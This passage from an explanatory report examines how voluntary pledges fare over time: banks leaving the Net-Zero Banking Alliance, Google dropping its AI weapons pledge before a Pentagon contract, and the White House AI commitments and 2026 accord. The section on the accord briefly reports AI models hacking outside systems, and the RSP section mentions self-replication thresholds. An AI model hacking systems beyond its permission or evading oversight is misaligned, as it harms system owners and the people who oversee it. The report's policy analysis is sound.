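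Four more of the largest American banks soon left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance too. Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down* reports that Canada's six biggest banks left in January 2025 and said they would continue their climate efforts on their own. HSBC, UBS and Barclays left that summer.

The remaining members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance tried to save it by weakening its requirements. In April 2025 they voted to stop requiring members to align their financing with 1.5°C (ESG Today, *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*). In August the steering group proposed ending membership altogether, but urged banks to "remain steadfast in implementing their net-zero commitments" (UNEP FI, 2025). The members agreed to the proposal, and the alliance ceased operations on 3 October 2025. Its guidance on setting targets was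 to stay available (Bloomberg Law, *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus*, 2025).

The vote ended the alliance and its yearly reviews, but the targets that individual banks had published kept their formal status until each bank withdrew them.

### What the banks did next

Wells Fargo abandoned its emissions targets in February 2025, about two months after leaving the alliance. RBC and Scotiabank had promised to carry on outside the alliance, and did so for a little over a year before pulling back in 2026. The Canadian Press' *RBC, Scotiabank pull back on climate goals* (2026) reports that both dropped their 2030 targets and that Scotiabank also gave up its 2050 goal, while RBC kept net zero as a "long-term ambition".

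Other banks made smaller changes. HSBC kept its commitments but added a foreword to its transition plan that allows exceptions "within the intention of the policy", according to Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), a yearly report by campaign groups on the world's 65 largest banks. The report lists at least 12 banks that had updated their oil and gas policies since June 2025, eight of which had weakened them. One of the eight was Nordea, which had announced during the alliance's final vote that it stood by its climate targets. Nordea did not necessarily go back on that statement, because a bank can weaken a lending policy and still keep its targets.

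The decline was gradual at first. The TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, scores 36 large banks on their climate policies. In its 2025 assessment, summarised in e-mc2.gr's *No major banks have yet committed to stop funding new oil, gas*, 95 percent of the scores were unchanged from an already low level the year before, and the banks whose scores had changed had weakened their policies. A year later, TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) found that some banks had cancelled commitments outright, and that none of the banks it had assessed over the past three years had set a new 2030 target in 2026.

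The effect of leaving on the banks' lending is less clear. Banking on Climate Chaos calculates that the 65 banks provided $906 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, nearly 8 percent more than in 2024, although 26 of them reduced their financing. The campaigners think weaker policies contributed to the rise, but concede that nobody has firmly established a causal link.

Their own figures give some reason for doubt. The total had already risen in 2024, before almost all the departures. JPMorgan Chase's fossil fuel financing grew from $40.4 billion to $51.7 billion that year, although it was still a member for most or all of it. TD, CIBC and BMO, three of the Canadian banks that left in January 2025, cut their financing that year. The totals also include bonds and shares that banks helped companies sell, which the original pledge did not cover, so a rising total does not prove that a bank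 broke its promise.

The campaigners still expected banks to act on climate after the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) collapsed. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, they wrote that banks "are expected to uphold climate policies independent of the NZBA". They also wrote that the collapse had "freed banks to further unwind" their targets. In their view, then, banks were still obliged to keep their climate policies but would face fewer consequences if they didn't.

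### Why announcing a target paid more than missing it cost

One explanation is that nobody was responsible for checking whether companies met their targets. A company announces a target when it wants attention, but others may not notice when it falls due. In the 2020 sample, journalists covered a missed target only if the company had itself admitted missing it. The raters appear to have given credit for having a target, and a company like Finnair, which replaces each target before it expires, always has one. The NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate, we need to hold companies to account* similarly criticizes the present system for rewarding ambition over action.

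The data partly support this explanation. Companies that received more press coverage about their emissions met more of their targets and let fewer disappear. Yet disappearances were more common in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under greater pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. If they are right, a disclosure rule needs to make companies report on each target until its end date, or it may encourage them to stop mentioning the ones they expect to miss.

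Lack of checking explains much less in the banks' case, because UNEP FI reviewed their reports and newspapers around the world covered their departures. But UNEP FI had little power over the banks. The Commitment Statement set no penalty for falling short, and a bank that disliked the reviews could leave.

Politics better explains the departures. In November 2024, conservative state attorneys general sued the asset managers BlackRock and State Street, citing their membership of net-zero coalitions as evidence of illegal collusion. TriplePundit's *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage* says that both firms cancelled those memberships shortly afterwards. Donald Trump had won the presidential election that month, and a bank that stayed in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance risked a similar lawsuit from officials on the winning side.

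An antitrust complaint about a coalition gives a bank no reason to drop its own target. When RBC and Scotiabank dropped theirs, they cited government policy and rising energy demand. Scotiabank mentioned American cuts to clean energy support and the Carney government's decision to end Canada's consumer carbon tax. The banks had written in 2021 that they expected governments to do their part, so they could say they had given fair warning, but they had not said that their own promise depended on it.

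Politics cannot explain why companies escaped a penalty for missing their 2020 targets. The results came out in 2021, when the banks founded their alliance and governments were still encouraging such pledges.

The banks may also have escaped punishment because so many of them left together. In the reputation model, a company loses little by breaking its word if its customers have no better alternative. By the end of January 2025, Canadians could no longer switch to a large domestic bank that was still in the alliance. The final vote then ended the pledge for every member, so no single bank could be blamed.

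Even in a collective exit, someone has to go first, and Goldman Sachs left before any other large American bank. The effect of other banks leaving is also hard to separate from that of politics, because the American banks all faced the same threat in the same few weeks. Most plausibly, politics prompted the first departures and each one made the next easier. The companies that dropped their 2020 targets didn't have others leaving alongside them, but they hardly needed that because no one was paying attention.

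### Companies that did pay a price

The press covered three of the 88 companies that missed their 2020 targets: FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. Headlines mentioned the failure at FedEx and Kraft Heinz. From the day before the story to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares returned 5.8 percent less than their usual relation to the market would predict, and FedEx's returned 4.2 percent less. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Other news may have moved the shares, and Jiang and colleagues treat these as case studies, but both cases fit the idea that publicity makes a missed target expensive.

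All three companies had acknowledged in their own reports that they missed their targets. Jiang and colleagues therefore worry that the public may punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it, which would make quietly letting a pledge lapse the safest way to abandon it.

Shareholders have also sometimes objected when a company openly retreated from a pledge. In April 2025, two months after BP turned back towards oil and gas, about a quarter of the votes at its annual meeting went against re-electing the chairman. He had already announced that he would leave, and some shareholders may have voted against him for other reasons. BP did not reverse its decision.

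Companies can also be sued for "greenwashing", or making misleading environmental claims. In 2024 a Dutch court ruled that the airline KLM had misled customers with some of its advertising about sustainable flying. The court considered whether the advertisements were accurate when KLM ran them, so the ruling does little to help anyone hold a company to a sincere target that it later dropped.

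## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons

Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons had thousands of potential enforcers because the company's employees had demanded it, whereas few people were in a position to hold companies to their climate targets.

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, and leaks in March 2018 indicated that Google supplied some of the technology. In April, over 4,000 employees signed a petition asking management to stop the work and promise never again to "build warfare technology" (AI News, 2018). *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned in May, but IBTimes UK's later *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports only "several" resignations. The Arms Control Association noted that a Google executive reportedly told staff on 1 June that the company would not seek to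 extend its work on Maven. Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, gave the reason that "the backlash has been terrible for the company", according to the blog FastML.

### The list of 2018

Six days later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published Google's AI Principles in a post titled *AI at Google*. Google ruled out weapons and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and those whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights.

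It is unclear whether the list, as worded, would have barred Maven itself, because countries disagree about which norms of surveillance are accepted, and software that picks out objects in drone footage may or may not "directly facilitate" injury. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In judging a use, the company would also consider whether it was supplying a custom tool or a general-purpose one, like Gemini, the AI model it later sold to the Pentagon.

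In the post, Google also stated its "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", which is close to an amendment clause. Few readers would have taken this as a warning that Google might drop the weapons pledge. In the same post, Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

Unlike most public pledges, this one had an obvious recipient. Google's staff had asked for a promise, and the company gave them a narrower one than they wanted. This is close to the situation Scanlon describes in Principle F, in which someone wants an assurance and the speaker knowingly provides it.

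The list seems to have affected Google's conduct while it was in force. Later in 2018 the company dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), who worked on AI safety at the company's main AI laboratory, attributes this decision to the principles. In its 2023 progress report, Google (2023) still described the principles as its "technology ethics charter" and a way to "hold ourselves accountable".

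### The removal and Google's reasons

The list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to an archived copy cited by Jewish World Review. It was gone by 4 February. That day, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, presented revised principles in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post whose full title mentions only a 2024 report and "ongoing work". *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that when Bloomberg asked about the missing passage, a spokesperson sent its reporters the post.

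The revised principles replace refusals with procedures. Google's *Our AI Principles* commits the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In 2018, Google had pledged not to pursue technologies whose purpose contravened those legal principles.

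Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. As Turner understands it, Google's test is now whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. The 2018 post applied such a test to technologies with a material risk of overall harm, but it ruled out weapons separately, without weighing benefits against harms. Turner objects that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

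Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had become much more widespread and that companies in democratic countries needed to serve government and national security clients. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

The argument against the pledge is serious. If Google abstains, rival states will still build AI weapons, and a democracy's armed forces may have to face them with worse technology. When only a few private companies make the best models, their refusal also gives executives a say over defence policy that no voter gave them. And if the danger from rival states has grown since 2018, that bears on whether the pledge is still wise, not just on the sacrifice it requires.

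The 2018 principles already allowed Google to do a good deal of military work, so anyone who defends dropping the pledge has to explain why the company should be free to work on weapons and surveillance in particular. Turner argues that even if democracies need autonomous weapons to survive, Google could still supply the military under a contract that excludes some uses. He drafted such terms in a 25-page proposal but concedes that the Pentagon would have refused them. In practice, Google could therefore only accept the Pentagon's terms or walk away, and the case for accepting them depends on how far one trusts the government. Mayrhofer (2026) wrote in *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell* that the current American government's idea of a "lawful purpose" had repeatedly violated international law. If he is right, the contract is hard to defend by the values that Hassabis and Manyika invoked.

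Other critics suspected a commercial motive. All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act* argued that military and surveillance applications were becoming more lucrative. IBTimes UK reports that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned the reversal. Google did not restore the list. A year later, Google (2026) described its work as still guided by the principles "which we updated last year".

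### The Pentagon contract

Google's military work grew in steps. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. By December the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all defence personnel that ran on Gemini. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce for unclassified work. The remaining step was classified networks, which the military uses for tasks such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

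The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit all lawful uses of their models on these networks. Anthropic insisted on contractual limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon barred it from defence work and designated it a supply chain risk. About 250 Google employees then signed a petition organised by Turner, asking the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose a similar deal. Turner writes that senior managers kept telling him not to worry because Google's leaders would not sign one. If so, managers were still giving staff assurances more than a year after Google removed its written pledge.

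On 27 April more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google would otherwise be unable to see or stop harmful uses of its AI, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. The next day The Information reported that Google had signed an agreement with the Pentagon. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

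The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, it restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight and control. Turner says these restrictions do not bind the Pentagon, because the contract only says "should not". Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto any use.

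Google might have argued that this contract complied with the 2018 list, since Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. It would have had more trouble showing that the contract complied with the list's item on surveillance, because the contract restricts only domestic surveillance and Google has limited ways to find out what the Pentagon does on a classified network.

### Who still cited the old text

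Two of the employees who resigned over the contract held Google to the words it had deleted. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security who had signed the 2018 petition, quoted three of the four refusals in his farewell post in June. Turner, who resigned the same month, quoted the weapons and surveillance lines in his essay. On his last day, he pointed out to colleagues that Hassabis had removed these prohibitions and had then told staff nothing had changed. Both men knew the list was no longer in force, so their expectation was normative.

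Other objectors relied less on the pledge. The signers of the April letter appealed to "the values on which this company was built", in the parts quoted in Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries and wrote to colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would be "a net evil". The 2018 petitioners had opposed military work before the pledge existed, and some of the opposition in 2026 would probably have arisen without it.

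There is some evidence that employees relied on the pledge. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that departing employees told the BBC the military deals went beyond what they had expected when they joined. Liguori joined in 2023, while the list was in force. But when Biddle asked what had attracted her to DeepMind, she first mentioned its reputation as a place for research, so the pledge may have had little to do with her decision.

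In 2018 Google leaders Hassabis and Dean personally signed a separate pledge, as did DeepMind, to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google could not cancel that pledge by editing its principles. Turner thinks signers who stayed after the contract should explain how they are keeping the pledge, openly renounce it or resign. He credits Dean, who left in August 2026, with honouring his pledge, but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the contract.

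### Employees as enforcers

Employees got their way in 2018 but not in 2026, partly because the 2018 petition had more than six times as many signatures as the April 2026 letter. But the later signers included over 20 directors and vice presidents, and many worked at DeepMind, where Google develops Gemini.

Google also had more to lose by giving in to them. To leave Maven, it only had to decline to extend its work. In 2026, the Pentagon had given AI contractors until July to accept its terms, and Anthropic's treatment showed what a company risked by holding out. In the reputation model, the gain from dropping the pledge now included staying on good terms with the government. Refusing would also have achieved less, because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply classified networks. Turner believes Google could have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence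 earlier.

In February 2025 staff had even less to bargain over, because a successful protest against the edit would only have restored a passage on a web page, rather than stopping a particular piece of work as it would with a contract.

Threats to resign might have had more effect than any petition. Turner judged that Google would not care if a hundred research engineers quit, but that a few hard-to-replace people, perhaps even Dean alone, could stop the deal. He feared that a larger group would break up if management offered its senior members retention bonuses. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave, so we don't know whether such a threat would have worked. The employees known to have resigned over the contract did so after Google had signed it. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were afraid to speak out in case it damaged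 their careers. Google replied that it has strict policies against retaliation.

The expectation thus outlasted the pledge but did not keep Google out of the contract that its employees most opposed. It may have had some influence on narrower decisions. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review. The old pledge on weapons might well have required Google to withdraw, but fear of another Maven could also explain the decision. The restrictions in the classified contract resemble the limits that Anthropic had demanded two months earlier, so they more likely came from that dispute than from the 2018 list.

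In March 2026 The New York Times, in a report that Turner quotes, described some Pentagon officials as reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 under pressure from employees. Google employees' signatures on the brief for Anthropic added to the concern, and some officials in the Trump administration worried that the company could "bow out again". These officials had a predictive expectation, based on how Google had behaved the last time its staff protested. Turner thinks this expectation made the Pentagon more hesitant about the deal. It may also have given Google a reason to accept terms that left it little power to object later.

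## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

Google deleted its weapons pledge, but nobody withdrew the safety commitments that it and 15 other companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The president who had asked for them left office, and in 2026 another president obtained new voluntary commitments from six companies, five of which had signed the earlier ones.

### The eight commitments

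Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the first set on 21 July 2023, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it, the companies committed to:

1. test new models before major releases by *red-teaming* them, which means deliberately trying to make them fail or do harm, with help from outside experts;
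2. share information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. protect their unreleased *model weights*, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of a model;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses, for example through a "bug bounty" programme;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of origin;
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for;
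7. prioritise research on risks to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the 2023 commitments were much more exact than others. The companies agreed to pay significant attention in red-teaming to whether a model could make weapons easier to build, help with cyberattacks, control physical systems or copy itself. The seventh commitment would be hard to break, because in it they "commit generally" to aims such as advancing privacy and protecting children.

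The July text also had a narrow scope. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could have signed without ever releasing a model it covered. Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For them, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best model, so the commitments could cover new models from companies behind the frontier. Apple signed in July 2024.

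The companies said they intended the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They mentioned neither a date nor the president's term. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", so the companies may have expected a law to replace them soon.

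A company that wanted to leave early could point to the word "intend". On Owens's account, someone who only announces an intention may change his mind if he gives fair warning. But the company would still have to give that warning and explain why it had used "commit" for everything else.

A company could also claim that the condition for ending the commitments had already been met, since the companies did not say whose regulations would count. The European Union has passed its AI Act, and California now makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish. Critics could reply that the European act does not protect Americans and that California's law leaves out subjects such as bias and watermarking. Nobody has the authority to settle the argument, so the end of the commitments is almost as uncertain as if they had no stated term.

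### After the sponsor left

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which the White House had been preparing alongside the commitments. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and a new president can cancel it. The commitments were statements by the companies, so rescinding the order did not cancel them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that they "were not undone".

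Nothing in the White House text suggests that the companies made their promises to Biden alone, so his departure did not release them. The text describes duties to the public, including a duty to "earn the people's trust". Even if the companies made their promises to the presidency, Trump inherited the power to release them and did not use it.

People therefore had good reason to think the companies still owed them what they had promised. But the change of government removed much of the pressure on the companies. Biden's officials had said they would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", which is what Ederer and Stremitzer recommend to people who cannot enforce a promise. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Trump soon ordered agencies to promote AI "free from ideological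 bias", and his order did not mention discrimination. A company might now irritate the administration by advertising its research on bias, which had pleased Biden's officials.

### What the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

To find out whether companies kept the commitments after January 2025, we first need to know how well they kept them before. Wang and colleagues supply most of that baseline. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got one point if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two team members separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

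The average score was 53.3 percent (the abstract gives 54). OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3 percent. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, test their models.

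Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but that can't be right. No company scored above two thirds, so the five that scored anything could have raised the average to at most 20.8 percent.)

A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, because Wang and colleagues looked only at what companies chose to publish. The companies had promised to publish only the public reports described in the sixth commitment, and they have good reason to keep some security details secret. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough for two of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

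High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking was 92.2 percent, but several companies got full marks only because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

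The vague wording allowed people to judge the same conduct differently. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, objecting that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. He granted, however, that the language was so loose that such a programme "arguably complies with the commitment". Wang and colleagues, whose evidence extends about five months further, gave OpenAI both points for bug bounties. Either OpenAI had improved its programme by then or Wang and colleagues read the commitment more generously.

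Stein-Perlman's complaint shows that some people held the companies to the text while it was in force, and journalists did too. For the first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or reporting to the public. The companies that replied evidently thought the question deserved an answer, but replying took little effort. Transformer quotes Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC as saying that companies had adopted the "trappings" of responsible development "without a lot of the follow-through".

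It is also unclear how much of this conduct the commitments caused. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better fit the first group's ordinary business. All 16 companies publicised their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent and the other companies 40.7 percent, but the companies that joined may already have cared more about safety or had more staff to document it.

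The evidence ends on 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump took office, so the study cannot show whether anything persisted after that. To find out, someone would have to score the same companies again, preferably along with some that never signed, such as Elon Musk's xAI. Even then, a few scores could change for reasons unrelated to the companies. All 16 earned a point for belonging to a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration has since renamed and given a different mission.

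### The commitments that vanished from Anthropic's website

In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. They had been on a page called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", which Anthropic had since renamed its Transparency Hub. The deleted commitments included promises to share information about risks and to research bias and discrimination.

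The timing suggested that Anthropic was adjusting to the new administration, as other technology companies were doing by removing language about diversity. But Anthropic had kept its commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which the Biden White House had also arranged. If Anthropic had wanted to erase its dealings with the previous administration, it would probably have removed those too. Anthropic might instead have wanted to drop only what the new administration disliked.

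Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to the Midas Project's posts that the removal was unintentional and that the company was working on a fix. He added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments". Clark thus confirmed the commitments' formal status at Anthropic at the time. He also gave a new assurance, under a president who had not asked for it, to people who wanted to know whether the company still followed the commitments. If Anthropic stopped following them now, it could hardly argue that they had ended with Biden's term.

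A small organisation got a quick answer by checking a web page, partly because it asked for so little. Anthropic could say that nothing had changed without giving up revenue or delaying a model, whereas Google's employees were asking their company to refuse a Pentagon contract. The episode is good evidence that somebody still expected the commitments to count, and that Anthropic preferred not to be seen dropping them. We learn little from it about what the company would have done if keeping them had required a large sacrifice.

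The summary on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, lists related voluntary commitments under most of its headings. These include the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse. The eight White House commitments of 2023 are not among those listed. Their absence is weak evidence that Anthropic has abandoned them, because the summary includes only a selection of commitments and the company keeps its full list separately.

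Much of the work Anthropic describes would satisfy the 2023 text. The company says it has outsiders test its models, pays people who find flaws in its safeguards, shares information through the Frontier Model Forum and publishes a report with each new family of models. The watermarking commitment barely applies to Anthropic because Claude produces text and speech but no images, and the White House text exempts the default voices of AI assistants.

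But Anthropic now also cites the later international commitments as a reason for this work, and since December 2025 it has had a separate framework for complying with California's law and other regulations. If it still tests for dangerous capabilities, the cause could be the promise of 2023, a later promise, the law or its own judgement that testing is sensible. When a company makes several commitments on one subject, it is harder to tell from its conduct whether any one of them has had an effect.

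### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had all signed the earlier commitments but did not sign the accord.

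The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its terms. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent it from hacking other systems;
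2. an internal team with the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who makes the same check;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The second and fourth layers address the risk that executives will ignore internal safety warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A warning that must also reach independent directors is harder to ignore, provided that the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

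The companies wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but that each of them was committed to taking the steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies". That is a stronger statement than the one from 2023. A signatory cannot easily excuse itself later by pointing out that Congress never passed a law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The phrase adds no penalty, and a company that ignores the accord will break no law. On most theories of promising, the phrase adds no moral obligation either, since a sincere promise already binds morally. But it could matter in an argument about what the companies meant. If a company later says that it had only stated a policy it was free to change, critics could answer that the president called the document morally binding when the company's leader signed it, and that the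 company had every opportunity to object.

Signatories and officials expected different things from the accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. Someone who shares Amodei's view will treat the accord as a temporary substitute for regulation, much as Biden's officials treated the 2023 commitments. For someone who shares Sacks's view, the accord makes regulation less necessary, so a company that breaks it would be breaking the bargain that spared it from regulation.

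### The two texts compared

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, in three rounds | Six companies and the president |
| Precision | Eight subjects, ranging from specific tests to general aims | Four layers of control, with no common method of testing |
| Duration | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | Companies are committed whether or not a law requires the steps |
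| Who checks | Nobody in particular | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Penalty for falling short | None | None |

Wang and colleagues concluded that voluntary commitments should be precise, suited to the particular company, and open to public verification. The accord is somewhat more precise than the 2023 text, since it is easier to tell whether a company has an outside auditor than whether it has done enough research on privacy. But the companies did not agree on what a model must pass before release, so two of them could have equally good auditors and very different standards. They promised to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which also lets them change what the accord requires without formally amending it.

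The 2026 accord is no better tailored to individual companies than the 2023 White House commitments were. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for asking companies that hardly develop models to protect model weights. Nvidia develops models but makes most of its money from chips, yet it agreed to the same four layers of the accord as OpenAI.

On monitoring, the accord is a clear advance over the 2023 commitments, which assigned the task to nobody. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, it may prefer a lenient one. In the terms that Republic World quotes, the auditor also reports to the company's board, not to the public, so the audit does little to help outsiders discover a breach. The 2023 commitments at least required public reports on important new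 models.

Both texts are public. In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed to another voluntary framework, under which the government can review their most advanced models, but the government kept its terms private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). The following month, AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders can expect the companies to honour it in general, but they can't identify a specific term that a company has broken.

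The accord does not clearly replace the 2023 commitments. It leaves out most of their subjects, including watermarking, bias and bug bounties. The commitments were also meant to last until regulations arrived, and the accord is only another voluntary pledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have now made two sets of promises at the White House, to presidents from opposing parties, and have formally ended neither. When Trump leaves office, people will be able to ask whether the accord still applies, as they asked about the earlier commitments in 2025. The companies will find it harder to answer that the accord lapsed with his presidency, since they said they would act whether or not anyone required it.

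It should be easy to see whether each company appoints an outside auditor and a board committee, which would be the first signs that it is keeping the accord. Anthropic's November 2026 pause in the general release of new advanced models is not such a sign, because the accord calls for controls and audits and does not mention pauses. Even the appointments could have another cause. Basu reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned investors, in a leaked prospectus, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read that may well want an independent committee and an outside auditor, whatever Anthropic signed at the White House.

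## Anthropic's pause pledge: what it said and what people took it to mean

Anthropic signed both White House texts, but its best-known safety promise came from its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). From September 2023 until February 2026, the policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic changed the wording during that period, and some people outside the company understood the pledge to be stricter than the text.

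### How the first version worked

Anthropic (2023) modeled the policy's structure on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) set the precautions required for models with certain capabilities. ASL-1 was for models that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. By a catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Claude 2 belonged to ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet much help to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than it was with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

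Each level had two sets of precautions. Containment measures, which mainly protect a model's weights from theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model of that level. Deployment measures, such as automated detection of misuse, had to be ready before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model.

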